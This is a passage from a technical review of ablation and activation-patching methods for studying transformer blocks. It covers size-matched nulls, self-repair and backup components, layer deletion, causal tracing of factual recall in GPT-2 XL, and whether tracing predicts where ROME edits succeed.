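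A simple test is to ablate the MLP block at the first token alone. If this causes most of the drop, extreme values are the likely reason. In LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop or line break needs the same test. Mean ablation preserves the extreme values only if these positions have their own means. Suppose a coordinate is 2,500 at the first of 100 positions and near zero elsewhere. Its mean over all positions is about 25. Inserting that mean everywhere removes the extreme value from the first token and adds about 25, over 100 times the median, to all the others. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* avoided this by computing one mean for first tokens and another for the rest.

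### Fragile positions

Replacing a block's output shifts the residual stream, and at a sensitive point in the network, an equally large shift in an unrelated direction might do just as much damage. Kousar and Zia (2026) designed a control for this in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. MambaVision is a family of image classifiers that combine attention with Mamba modules, which pass information along the sequence of image patches. They ablated attention and Mamba modules one at a time, but not the MLP blocks.

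Mean ablation changes a module's output $m(x)$ by $\Delta = \mu - m(x)$. A size-matched null adds a scrambled version of this change to the original output:

$$m(x) + \Pi\Delta \quad \text{(shuffled)} \qquad\qquad m(x) + S\Delta \quad \text{(sign-flipped)}$$

$\Pi$ shuffles the entries of $\Delta$ in the same random order for every image and patch. $S$ leaves the entries in place but multiplies each by +1 or −1 at random. Both nulls disturb the stream at the same point and by the same distance as the real ablation, but in a direction that no longer matches what the module computed. Sign-flipping is the weaker test because about half the coordinates change exactly as they do in the real ablation.

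The content effect of module $b$ is the accuracy under the null minus the accuracy under the real ablation, in percentage points:

$$C_b = 100 \times \mathbb{E}_i\big[\mathbf{1}_{\text{null}}(i) - \mathbf{1}_{\text{real}}(i)\big]$$

Each $\mathbf{1}(i)$ is 1 if the model classifies image $i$ correctly and 0 otherwise. A positive $C_b$ means that the real ablation lowers accuracy more than a disturbance of the same size. Kousar and Zia measured $C_b$ on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with ten shuffles per module. For comparison, they ran the same test on the attention modules of two ordinary vision transformers, Swin-T and DeiT-Small.

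| Model | Average drop per module (points) | Highest $C_b$ | Lowest $C_b$ | Content share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | +0.190 | −0.163 | 0.20 |
| MambaVision-S | 0.21 | +0.245 | −0.325 | 0.42 |
| MambaVision-B | 0.11 | +0.135 | −0.011 | 0.25 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | +1.007 | −1.250 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | +4.222 | −8.749 | 0.91 |

In MambaVision-T, the smallest model of its family, the nulls reproduced the damage almost exactly. The content effect averaged −0.016 points over its 12 modules, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. Ablating the attention module L2B4 lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, the largest drop of any module, but the shuffled null lowered it by 1.29. A sweep of ablations alone would therefore be misleading, because it would rank L2B4 as the most important module in the model. Disturbances of equal size lowered accuracy by 0.58 points at the position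 of one attention module and by only 0.08 at that of one Mamba module. Depth may explain this difference, because the Mamba modules come before the attention modules in every stage of the network.

The test can detect content, as it did in DeiT-Small. Ablating that model's second attention layer caused a 9.7-point drop, compared with 5.4 points for the null. The model's average content effect was only −0.108 points because positive and negative effects partly cancel, so this result would have been missed by looking only at the average.

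Ablating a MambaVision module also causes only a small drop, which leaves little room for a content effect. The content share in the table corrects for this by comparing the typical size of the content effects with that of the drops. It is 0 if the nulls reproduce every drop and 1 if the content effects are as large as the drops. On this scale MambaVision-T is close to Swin-T, and DeiT-Small is the exception. The nulls therefore show only that the drop from ablating a single MambaVision module is weak evidence about whether it has specific content, not that the modules lack such content.

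The shuffled null can damage the network more than the ablation does. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, it caused a drop of 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the real ablation. This may be because shuffling can move large values into coordinates that are normally small. Sign-flipping avoids this problem, and in MambaVision-T it gave an average content effect of −0.005 points, nearly the same as with shuffling. Results from a single shuffle can also be unreliable. For the first module of Swin-T, one shuffle gave a content effect of 1.65 points, but the average over ten was 0.32.

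The outcome also depends on the metric. Real and null ablations of MambaVision-T differed in the log-probability of the correct class, by up to about 0.1 nats for a single module, but hardly differed in that class's rank among the 1,000 classes. Kousar and Zia interpret this as a change in the model's confidence rather than in its evidence, because rescaling all the logits changes log-probabilities but not ranks. Language-model sweeps often use log-probability, so reporting the correct token's rank as well would help.

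Kousar and Zia also tried resampling from other images. This changes the output by the difference between two samples, so its average squared size is

$$\mathbb{E}\|m(x') - m(x)\|^2 = 2\,\mathbb{E}\|m(x) - \mu\|^2,$$

which makes the disturbance about $\sqrt{2}$ times as large as under mean ablation. Resampling did significantly more damage in 7 of the 12 modules and less in none. Some of the extra damage from resampling may therefore come from its size, in addition to any misleading information it inserts.

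Removing all six attention modules of MambaVision-T together caused a drop of 20.58 points, 6.96 times the sum of the drops from removing each one alone. Across the three model sizes and both types of module, this ratio ranged from 3.7 to 8.4. Self-repair could be one reason, if the remaining modules can make up for one missing module but not for six.

Large disturbances might compound in this way regardless of their content, so the groups need a null as well. If each module gets its own shuffle, the disturbances point in unrelated directions and don't add up as the real ones can. Using one shuffle for all the modules in a stage keeps them aligned. With this stricter null, the drop for the six attention modules was 7.81 points, compared with 20.58 originally, so most of the group's drop depended on its content. But for pairs of neighbouring modules, the aligned null reproduced most of the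 extra damage.

The procedure does not depend on the type of module, so the same control works for an MLP block in a language model. The result may not carry over, because it comes from attention and Mamba modules in image classifiers. The difference between MambaVision and DeiT-Small shows how much results can vary even among those.

### The controls, in order

Running the same ablation on **an unrelated task** comes first because it needs only new prompts. It can reveal blocks that supply something every behaviour needs. Huang selected five attention heads in GPT-2 small for their effect on copying, then ablated them on simple additions. Log-probability fell by 0.412 nats on copying, 0.139 more than on addition, so about two thirds of the drop also appeared on addition. Random sets of five heads produced a difference at least as large often enough to give a p-value of 0.078. In a larger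 run with 500 examples, the difference shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). The same test did support specificity in DistilGPT2 (p = 0.001).

GPT-2 small got none of the additions right, so addition is a poor comparison task. A better one is a task the model does well, with prompts of similar length and style, and the comparison should use normalised drops. Equal drops on two tasks don't prove that a block is generic, because it may do specific work for both. Comparing against several unrelated tasks is therefore better than comparing against one. Li and Subramani ran such cross-task comparisons on whole circuits.

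The next comparison is with **random blocks at a similar depth**, because a sweep has already measured them. Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads and another 1,000 that replaced each selected head with a different one from the same layer. Ablating the fully random sets lowered the copying score by 0.029 nats on average, and ablating the layer-matched sets lowered it by 0.051, both far less than the 0.412 for the selected heads. The selected heads had an unusually large effect on copying, but Huang could not show that the effect was specific to copying.

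Ablating random components sometimes hurts performance more than ablating the chosen ones. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) ranked the 324 attention heads of Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells, by how well their attention matched known regulatory links between genes. The intact model scored 0.704 at predicting which genes respond when another gene is suppressed, where 0.5 is chance. Ablating the 50 top-ranked heads did not change the score significantly (0.701), but ablating 20 random heads lowered it significantly, to 0.697.

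This control is weaker for MLP blocks because each layer has only one block. A researcher can compare a block with its neighbours, say two on each side. The p-value in Huang's method is $(k+1)/(B+1)$, where $B$ is the number of comparisons and $k$ is how many match or exceed the selected component's effect. With four neighbours, the p-value can't fall below 0.2, however large the drop. Layer 0 has no earlier neighbours. The control is more informative for groups of blocks, because there are many ways to choose, for example, four blocks from the middle half of a model.

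The last control is a **size-matched null**. The researcher shuffles the change that ablating the MLP block makes to the residual stream, keeping its size the same, and subtracts the drop this causes from the drop caused by the ablation. Each shuffle needs another run, so it makes sense to use this control only on blocks that passed the first two, with ten shuffles per block and a sign-flipped version as a check.

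The size-matched null tests only whether the direction of the change matters. In the toy model with two blocks, zeroing block 1 changes $h$ from 3 to 0, and the margin falls by 3. If a shuffle moves this change of −3 to a coordinate that no later component uses, the margin stays at 3. The content effect is then 3, even though block 1 writes the same number on every input. The null can therefore rule out fragility, but it can't distinguish a block that does the task from one that supplies something the task needs.

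In language models, extreme values make both versions of the null an unfair comparison. If the real ablation zeroes a value of 2,500, shuffling leaves that value intact and subtracts 2,500 from another coordinate. Sign-flipping either removes the value, as the real ablation does, or doubles it. One solution is to leave the few extreme coordinates untouched in both the real ablation and the null, and to measure their effect separately.

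## When a small drop does not show that the block is idle

Ablating a block may barely change the score even if the block does the task. One possible reason is redundancy, as in the earlier case where either of two components was enough to produce the answer. If two blocks each write $3x$ to the answer channel of the toy model, removing either one lowers the margin from 6 to 3, and the model still gets every answer right. The drop appears in the logit difference, unless a later block gives the same output for $3x$ as for $6x$. The other possible reason is self-repair, in which later components respond to the changed residual stream and offset part of the damage.

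### A toy model with a backup

Adding one more block gives the two-block model self-repair. Block 2 still writes $3x$ to $S$. The new block 3, which replaces the earlier squaring block, writes $2x$ to $S$, but only if $|S| < 1$. In the intact model, $S$ is always +3 or −3 when it reaches block 3, so block 3 writes nothing.

| Intervention | $S$ before block 3 | Block 3 adds | Margin | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
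| None | $3x$ | 0 | 3 | – |
| Block 2 at its mean | 0 | $2x$ | 2 | 1 |
| Block 3 at its mean | $3x$ | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Both at their means | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Block 2's output from the opposite input | $-3x$ | 0 | −3 | 6 |

Removing block 2 alone lowers the margin by 1 and removing block 3 alone doesn't change it, but removing both lowers it by 3. The interaction, $3 - (1 + 0) = 2$, is the margin that block 3 supplies when block 2 is removed. A mean-ablation sweep would rank block 2 as minor and block 3 as idle, although the model needs at least one of them to answer.

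Whether block 3 makes the repair depends on what replaces block 2's output, as in the dropout example from *Causal scrubbing*. Replacing the output with its mean leaves $S$ at 0, so block 3 acts. Replacing it with the output from an opposite or random input leaves $S$ at +3 or −3, so block 3 does not act. Partial ablation can do more harm than complete ablation. Halving block 2's output leaves $S$ at $1.5x$, which is too large for block 3 to act, so the drop is 1.5 instead of 1.

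### How later layers react in a trained model

McGrath and colleagues looked for such reactions in their Chinchilla model, using prompts from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements. For each prompt they took the token that the model ranked first and computed every layer's direct contribution $c_j$ to its logit. They then resampled the output of one attention or MLP layer, $k$, and computed the contributions again. The compensation is the total change in everything after that layer:

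$$\text{compensation}_k = \sum_{j \text{ after } k}\big(c_j^{\,k \text{ ablated}} - c_j^{\,\text{intact}}\big)$$

In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute substantially more, while other attention layers hardly changed. This compensation is called the Hydra effect. Researchers had earlier attributed such compensation to dropout, but this model was trained without it.

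Many late MLP layers reacted differently. They lowered the logit of the favoured token in the intact model, and lowered it less after an attention layer that promoted the token was ablated. McGrath and colleagues call this erasure. In the measurements, it can look like a backup. Suppose, in place of the backup example, that block 2 writes $4x$ and a later block always writes $-S/4$, which is $-x$. The margin is 3. Zeroing block 2 removes a direct contribution of 4, but the later block then writes 0 too, so the margin falls by only 3. The formula gives a compensation of 1, even though the model has no other way to get the answer.

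Compensation was strongest after ablations in the middle and later layers. At attention layer 23 of 32, a linear fit of compensation against direct effect explained 92% of the variance, which measures how predictable the compensation was rather than how much of the loss it restored. At the middle layers, later components restored about 70% of the lost logit, so ablating a layer that directly contributed 1 to the logit would lower it by only about 0.3. For ablations in early layers, much of the compensation came from attention, but at layer 23 almost all of it came from MLP layers that reduced the logit less than they normally do.

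The 70% figure comes from lines fitted to ablated attention layers, so it is not an estimate for a sweep over MLP blocks, where the finding about erasure matters more. A block that lowers the favoured answer will tend to show a negative drop when ablated, so a reader could wrongly conclude that it interferes with the computation. McGrath and colleagues add that such a block may have no clear meaning in terms of the prompt, because it responds to what the model is already predicting.

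Resampling hid the backup in the toy model but not here, probably because the toy has only two answers, so an output from another input often strongly supports the wrong one. When many facts are possible, another prompt's output mostly just removes support for the favoured token.

### Normalisation and a few neurons

Ablating a whole layer is a drastic change, and smaller ablations might have produced cleaner results. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* tested this by resampling single attention heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for most models. It defined repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's own direct effect. If ablating a head removes a direct effect of 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have repaired 0.3.

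Many late heads showed repair on the 2% of tokens where their direct effects were largest. The amount of repair varied widely. On some tokens later components offset almost nothing, and on others they overshot, so the model did better without the head. Because of this variation, no correction factor can turn a measured drop into the drop that would have occurred without repair.

Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed repair, although only the final normalisation comes after them. If the rescaling described earlier raises all logits by 2%, a logit of 15 gains 0.3, which could offset much of one head's contribution. A logit difference of 3 gains only 0.06, which is another reason to prefer logit difference as a metric.

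On the selected tokens, rescaling offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, after the paper limited each token's value to the range 0–100%. The paper treats this as a rough indication. Elsewhere it describes the figure as 30% of the *repair*, which is a different ratio and would be a smaller amount whenever repair is incomplete.

The rest came from later heads and MLP blocks, where a few neurons often accounted for much of the repair. On over 40% of the selected tokens, the strongest repairing neuron among the 11,008 in Llama-7B's last MLP block offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect. Many of the repairing neurons lowered the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterwards, which is erasure at the level of neurons. The strongest repairing neurons also varied from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more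 than 16% of the tokens examined.

### Standing counterweights and dormant backups

The older studies could not easily distinguish a component that switches on after an ablation from one that was already opposing the answer. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* separates the two cases by gradually changing a signal in four instruction-tuned models that judge whether statements are true. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which the paper calls the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the model's total effect on the verdict.

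The paper set the core to different doses $\lambda$ of its normal signal. A dose of 1 leaves the core unchanged, −1 gives it the value from a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. It then measured how much each later neuron or other direction $r$ contributed to the verdict and fitted a line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The paper calls these 52 directions counterweights, because they oppose the core's signal and weaken as it weakens. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½, with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91. Block 3 in the toy would fail this test, because it adds $2x$ at a dose of 0 and nothing at the other four doses.

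The candidates all had output weights that promote or suppress words for truth or falsehood, so we can't generalise from 52 out of 68 to other kinds of component. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the repair that the paper checked. This need not contradict the earlier 30%, since the two papers used different interventions and divided by different quantities.

The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small is a familiar example of apparent backup. Three of its attention heads copy the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that removing all three lowers a margin of 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* tested ten heads in the same circuit and found that seven followed its linear rule, all as counterweights. The papers disagree about whether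 such heads switch on when others are removed or were opposing the answer all along. Either way, single ablations underestimate how much the three name-copying heads contribute.

To find the backups, *Conditional Co-Ablation* measures each head's effect in the intact model and again with the three main heads removed, then ranks the heads by how much their effects grow. This ranking placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed on the intact model alone. The method did not work when random sets of three heads with similar effects on the output were removed instead of the main three, so general damage doesn't explain the result.

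The paper also proves that measurements on the intact model can't always identify a backup. For example, as long as block 2 works, block 3 writes exactly what a block with no function would write. The experiments covered only attention heads, but the proof also applies to MLP blocks.

### Deleting and swapping whole layers

Redundancy also seems widespread in the middle of language models. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted one layer at a time, attention and MLP together, from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, and also swapped neighbouring layers. Without retraining, the altered models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy on a million tokens of general text. That range must exclude the first layer, because deleting or swapping it was catastrophic. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia but much less in GPT-2.

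Swapping middle layers did less harm than deleting them. A swap keeps every weight but changes the order, so these layers can't form a strict chain in which each one depends on the one just before it. Lad and colleagues suggest that residual connections lead training to build many short paths, which contribute to the prediction somewhat like votes. If so, the model tolerates the loss of a layer because the other paths were already active, and no component has to react. The experiments fit this explanation but don't identify the paths.

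A middle layer may do important work even if the model performs well without it. The result comes from removing one layer at a time, and the MambaVision ablations showed that removing a group together can reduce performance by several times the sum of the drops from removing each part alone. Lad and colleagues also acknowledge that averaging over many tokens may hide effects on particular kinds of token. If an altered model keeps 95% of its accuracy on general text, the lost 5% could include every example of the task under study.

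### Why patching can flip an answer that no ablation flips

Redundancy affects patching and ablation differently. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, derives the difference for a model whose decision depends on the sign of a sum. Suppose a component adds $u_B$ to the score on the prompt under test and $u_A$ on a donor prompt that needs the opposite decision. Then

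$$\text{change from patching} = u_A - u_B, \qquad \text{change from zeroing} = -u_B.$$

The effect of patching a block depends on how much its contributions to the two prompts differ, while the effect of ablating it depends only on its contribution to the current prompt. Neither effect limits how large the other can be.

If two blocks each contribute −0.5 on the prompt under test and +1 on the donor, and nothing else enters the sum, the scores are −1 and +2. Patching either block alone changes the test prompt's score from −1 to $-0.5 + 1 = 0.5$, which flips the decision. Zeroing either block alone changes it to −0.5, which leaves the decision the same. A patching sweep would therefore identify both blocks as decisive, while an ablation sweep that counted changed answers would find neither. No other component changed its output in response to either intervention, so the disagreement between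 the sweeps is not, by itself, evidence of self-repair.

Deleting a larger set of contributions can cause "conditional collapse," in which the model treats two prompts alike and gets one of them wrong because nothing outside the set distinguishes them. Khemais tested this on small transformers that look up a value from a list of pairs. In one format the question shows the key, and in the other it shows a disguised key that the model must first translate. A model that can no longer tell the formats apart should make a predictable kind of error instead of failing at random.

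In one network, patching the first-layer MLP block flipped the answer 85% of the time. Deleting the directions in which the block's output differed between formats still left 57% of answers to disguised questions correct. Khemais takes this as evidence that the block is sufficient when patched but far from necessary. However, 99.3% of the answers were either correct or the answer obtained by taking the disguised key at face value. Choosing between those two at random would give about 50% correct, so the ablation may have removed most of the model's information about the format.

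Another network shows a risk in adding a block to an ablation. Deleting part of one attention head made the network mistranslate 93% of the undisguised keys, while it still answered 96.3% of the disguised questions correctly. When Khemais also deleted part of the same layer's MLP block, the network answered 99.7% of the undisguised questions correctly but took 97.7% of the disguised keys at face value. A researcher who tested only undisguised questions would conclude that the second deletion had repaired the model.

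These are tiny networks with synthetic tasks. Even in them, the exact conditions for collapse rarely hold. Khemais proposed a cut-off for when the theory works, but withdrew it after it failed on new combinations of deletions. The difference between the two formulas doesn't depend on that cut-off, because it follows from adding up contributions.

### Removing blocks before training

All of these interventions act on an already trained model, whose other weights developed alongside the missing component. In *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models*, Ikeda, Yano and colleagues (2025) instead trained models from scratch without MLP blocks in some layers, widening the remaining blocks to keep the parameter count almost the same. The models had 285 million to 1.2 billion parameters and 12 to 40 layers.

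Keeping MLP blocks in only 10% to 30% of the layers usually made the models worse, with perplexity on WikiText 1.6% to 19.1% higher than in the standard design. But models with blocks in 70% of the layers, all in the middle, consistently beat the standard design across several tasks. In a 12-layer model, the middle eight layers have wider blocks and the first two and last two have none. In the 12-layer and 24-layer models, keeping the blocks in the middle or towards the end generally worked better than near the start.

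The best of these models thus have no MLP block in layer 0, although in GPT-2 small that block ranked first in an ablation study of factual recall. The two results are compatible because ablation after training measures how much the finished weights depend on a block. If the block is absent from the start, other blocks can learn to do its computation during training, and here they also had extra width for it. A large drop in a finished model is therefore no evidence that a transformer needs an MLP block at that depth.

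A small drop may show that a trained model has a backup for the block, but it doesn't show that a new model would train equally well without that block. Ikeda and colleagues changed both the position and the width of the blocks, so their comparison can't separate how much removing a block hurt from how much enlarging the others helped.

### Remedies and what they cost

For a finished model, the check that takes the least compute is to compare each ablation's total effect with its direct effect, computed from outputs stored during the sweep. In the toy example, replacing block 2 with its mean has a direct effect of 3 and a total effect of 1, so later components must have offset 2 of the 3. The stored outputs show that block 3 is the component that changed. Freezing the final divisor, as described earlier, removes the contribution from rescaling.

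Direct effects are less useful for early blocks. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because they work through later components. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* notes that direct readouts become less reliable further from the output, which may be why earlier studies found compensating components only in late layers. A gap between direct and total effects can also come from erasure, so it is a reason to investigate a block but does not show that a backup exists.

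Ablating blocks jointly gives stronger evidence than ablating them one at a time. In a model with 24 MLP blocks, single ablations take 24 runs per prompt, all pairs take 276, and all triples take 2,024. A researcher who already suspects one block can use the approach in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, which keeps that block ablated and removes each of the other 23 in turn. This takes 23 new runs per prompt, because the original sweep supplies the other scores. This method can still miss a third block that acts only when the first two are gone.

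Ablating a backup removes its normal contribution as well as its response to the loss of the main block. To isolate that response, one can ablate the main block while holding the suspected backup at its output from the intact model. If the drop grows, the backup's change was helping. *Conditional Co-Ablation* did this with the heads it had identified, and the margin fell sharply. The test takes one run for each suspected backup. Larger joint ablations push the model further from its normal state, so they also need a size-matched null for the whole group.

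The reverse procedure restores blocks one at a time in a damaged run. In the toy, ablating both blocks gives a margin of 0. Inserting block 2's clean output brings the margin back to 3, but inserting block 3's has no effect because that output is zero. Letting block 3 compute a new output in the damaged run raises the margin to 2, which shows that it can supply the answer by itself. For 24 blocks, either method takes 24 runs plus one for the damaged baseline. Inserting saved outputs can reveal redundant blocks that were already active, but a dormant backup shows up only if it computes a new output in the damaged run.

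## What block-level studies found about facts and arithmetic

Researchers have used several methods to test the role of MLP blocks in recalling facts and adding small numbers. The best-known studies of facts date from 2022 and 2023 and use models that are now old and small, but much of the discussion about where a model stores a fact is still based on them. The work on addition is more recent and goes further by comparing the blocks' inputs with their outputs.

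### Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, recalls a fact about a named subject. Their method, causal tracing, restores parts of a damaged run. They first run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle", and save its activations. They then run it again after adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. In a third run they keep the noise but put back the saved value at one layer and token position. With $o$ for the correct answer, the effect of restoring that value is

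$$P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{noisy}}(o).$$

The noise has to be strong, because with much weaker noise the damaged run is too close to the clean one to tell components apart. Meng and colleagues used noise with three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings. Across 1,000 facts the model completed correctly without noise, this lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%, so a complete repair would raise it by about 18.5 percentage points.

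Restoring the whole residual stream at one layer regained the most, 8.7 points, around layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name. Meng and colleagues then restored only the outputs of MLP blocks. Restoring a single block had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring blocks together. The best window, layers 13 to 22, regained 6.6 points at the subject's last token. Restoring attention outputs at the same token regained only 1.6 points. Attention outputs mattered more at the end of the prompt.

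This is evidence that the combined outputs of those ten blocks carry information that helps decide the answer. It is weak evidence about layer 17 alone, where the plot peaks. It also doesn't show that the model needs these blocks, because Heimersheim and Nanda stress that restoring a damaged run tests whether components are sufficient, not necessary. Here, restoring the ten blocks produced only a little over a third of the repair.

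The average also hides differences between prompts. For each prompt, Meng and colleagues could usually find a window of MLP blocks that nearly restored the original probability (to 23.6% on average). Choosing the best window after seeing the results inflates this number, but the best position does vary. In a prompt about Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", not the last word of the name. In a prompt about the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, the model's prediction did not depend on "Electric".

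Another experiment comes closer to showing that the blocks compute something. Meng and colleagues restored the residual stream at the subject's last token, but froze the MLP outputs at that token at their values from the noisy run, so the blocks could not respond to the restored stream. Restoring the stream at the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring it at higher layers worked almost as well as before. Freezing attention outputs instead did not produce this difference between lower and higher layers.

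The lower layers therefore hold enough about the subject to recover the fact, but only if the MLP blocks that follow can process it. After the middle layers, recovery no longer depends on those blocks. One weakness is that the frozen outputs come from a run with a garbled subject, so they may give later layers wrong information as well as remove useful information. The experiment also freezes many blocks at once, so it can't show what any single block contributes.

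Meng and colleagues concluded that each middle MLP block takes in a vector identifying the subject and adds properties of that subject, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle blocks could store any fact equally well.

### How the corruption changes the peak

The peak in the middle layers depends partly on the noise. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts. It compared adding noise with swapping the subject for another of the same length in tokens, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. It restored five neighbouring MLP blocks at a time at the subject's last token. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16. With swapped subjects the peak hardly stood out, whether the measure was probability or logit difference. Across window sizes,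 the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects.

One reason could be that noise destroys more information. Garbling the name removes the information that the subject is a landmark and that it is the Eiffel Tower, and restored blocks can bring back both. A run on the Colosseum already contains the information that the subject is a landmark. This can't be the whole explanation, because the peak was also weaker when measured by logit difference, which cancels out information that supports Paris and Rome equally.

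The paper suggests that noise may also break the model's normal mechanisms, citing evidence from the indirect-object task. One attention head in layer 0 of GPT-2 small normally helps by detecting that a name has occurred before. With noise on the repeated name, the head's usual attention pattern largely disappeared, and the head appeared harmful on two of the three metrics. A sweep may therefore get the sign of a component's effect wrong, as well as its size, when the component receives inputs unlike any in training.

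The noise results are not simply an error, nor does the paper call them one. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, a 28-layer model from 2021, effects were more sharply concentrated in MLP blocks with swapped tokens than with noise. But a peak that shrinks by half or more under a reasonable change of method is weak evidence that a few middle layers hold the facts. Restoring several blocks together sharpens the peak further, as the earlier comparison of windows with single blocks showed.

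Both kinds of corruption also produced large effects in the first three layers. The paper sets these effects aside because the layer 0 MLP block strongly affects GPT-2's output on any task. This supports the earlier suspicion that layer 0 ranks high in sweeps for reasons largely unrelated to the task.

### What the early blocks add to a subject

Other experiments shifted the focus from the middle blocks to the early ones. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how factual information moves from the subject to the answer in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They tested each model on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly.

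The first experiment blocked the last position from attending to the subject's tokens over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. This lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60% when the window was in the middle to upper layers. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation (for example "is owned by"), lowered it by 35% to 45% at earlier layers. Predicting the answer therefore requires information that moves from the subject's position to the last position fairly late.

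To see what the subject's vector contains by then, Geva and colleagues passed it through the model's output matrix as if it were the final state and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2 XL, these included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". The *attributes rate* is the share of these tokens, after removing common words, that also appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. At the subject's last token, it rose through the layers to nearly 50%. The average of the subject's token embeddings scored only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J. Using only the best-scoring token from each name raised these rates to 19.3% and 28.6%. Most of these associations must therefore become readable in the network's layers rather than in the input embeddings.

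Geva and colleagues then zeroed the MLP outputs, and separately the attention outputs, at the subject's last token over ten consecutive layers and measured the attributes rate in a later layer. The early MLP blocks were the main source of the related words. In about 70% of predictions, attention heads in the upper layers extracted the one word that answered the question.

This ablation measures the attributes rate, not the model's answer, so it shows that the *readable associations* depend on the early blocks. The model could lose many words related to Iron Man and still name the right film studio. It could also keep dozens of them, lose the one word that matters, and name the wrong studio. Zeroing ten outputs in a row is also a large disturbance. The attention ablation partly controls for this, since it removes the same number of outputs at the same place, though not necessarily outputs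 of the same size.

The comparison with the embeddings is some evidence that the blocks compute the associations. The associated words are mostly unreadable at the input and readable later, and they depend on the blocks in between. But the readout uses the output matrix, so the embeddings could already hold the associations in a direction that this matrix doesn't translate into words. The early blocks would then only be converting them into a readable form.

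The results for early and middle blocks conflict less than they seem to. Meng and colleagues restored middle-block outputs from a clean run, so those outputs already reflected the early blocks' processing of the correct subject.

### Tracing does not predict where to edit

Meng and colleagues had a second argument for the middle layers. If a block stores a fact in its weights, changing those weights should change the fact. They developed an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which treats the block's output matrix $W$ as a memory. The key $k_*$ is the vector of neuron activations at the subject's last token, averaged over texts that end in the subject's name. The value $v_*$ is the output that the block should produce for that key. Written for column vectors, the new matrix is

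$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*},$$

where $C$ describes which neurons tend to be active together in ordinary text. Multiplying out gives $\hat W k_* = v_*$, so the edited block produces the new value exactly when it receives the key, and the factor $C^{-1}$ limits the change for other keys.

After editing, GPT-2 XL gave the new, false answer a higher probability than the true one in essentially every case across 7,500 tests, and in 96.4% of cases when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects that the edit should have left alone, the true answer was more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits generalised best when made at the subject's last token and around layer 18, close to the peak of the causal trace, and Meng and colleagues took this match as confirmation of the tracing result.

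The match holds for averages but not for individual facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced 652 facts in GPT-J one by one. Many peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that editing methods usually target, for example at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. They then edited each fact at nine different layers and scored each edit by how much of the possible gain in the false answer's probability it achieved:

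$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{edited}}(o_{\text{false}}) - p_{\text{original}}(o_{\text{false}})}{1 - p_{\text{original}}(o_{\text{false}})}$$

Edits generally did not work better at layers with a strong trace for the fact, although they should if tracing finds where the model keeps it. The correlation between trace strength and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6 and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the trace raised this to 94.8%.

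These percentages need some care because ROME left little variance to explain. Its average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the 94.7% probably reflects the difference between the last layer and the others. Even so, the trace explained only about 2% of the remaining variance. Hase and colleagues also used four editing methods to erase a fact, strengthen it, and make the model give the right answer to a noisy prompt like those used in tracing. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left more for the trace to explain, but the trace added at most 3.2 percentage points. The link was clearest for the noisy prompts, the version most like causal tracing.

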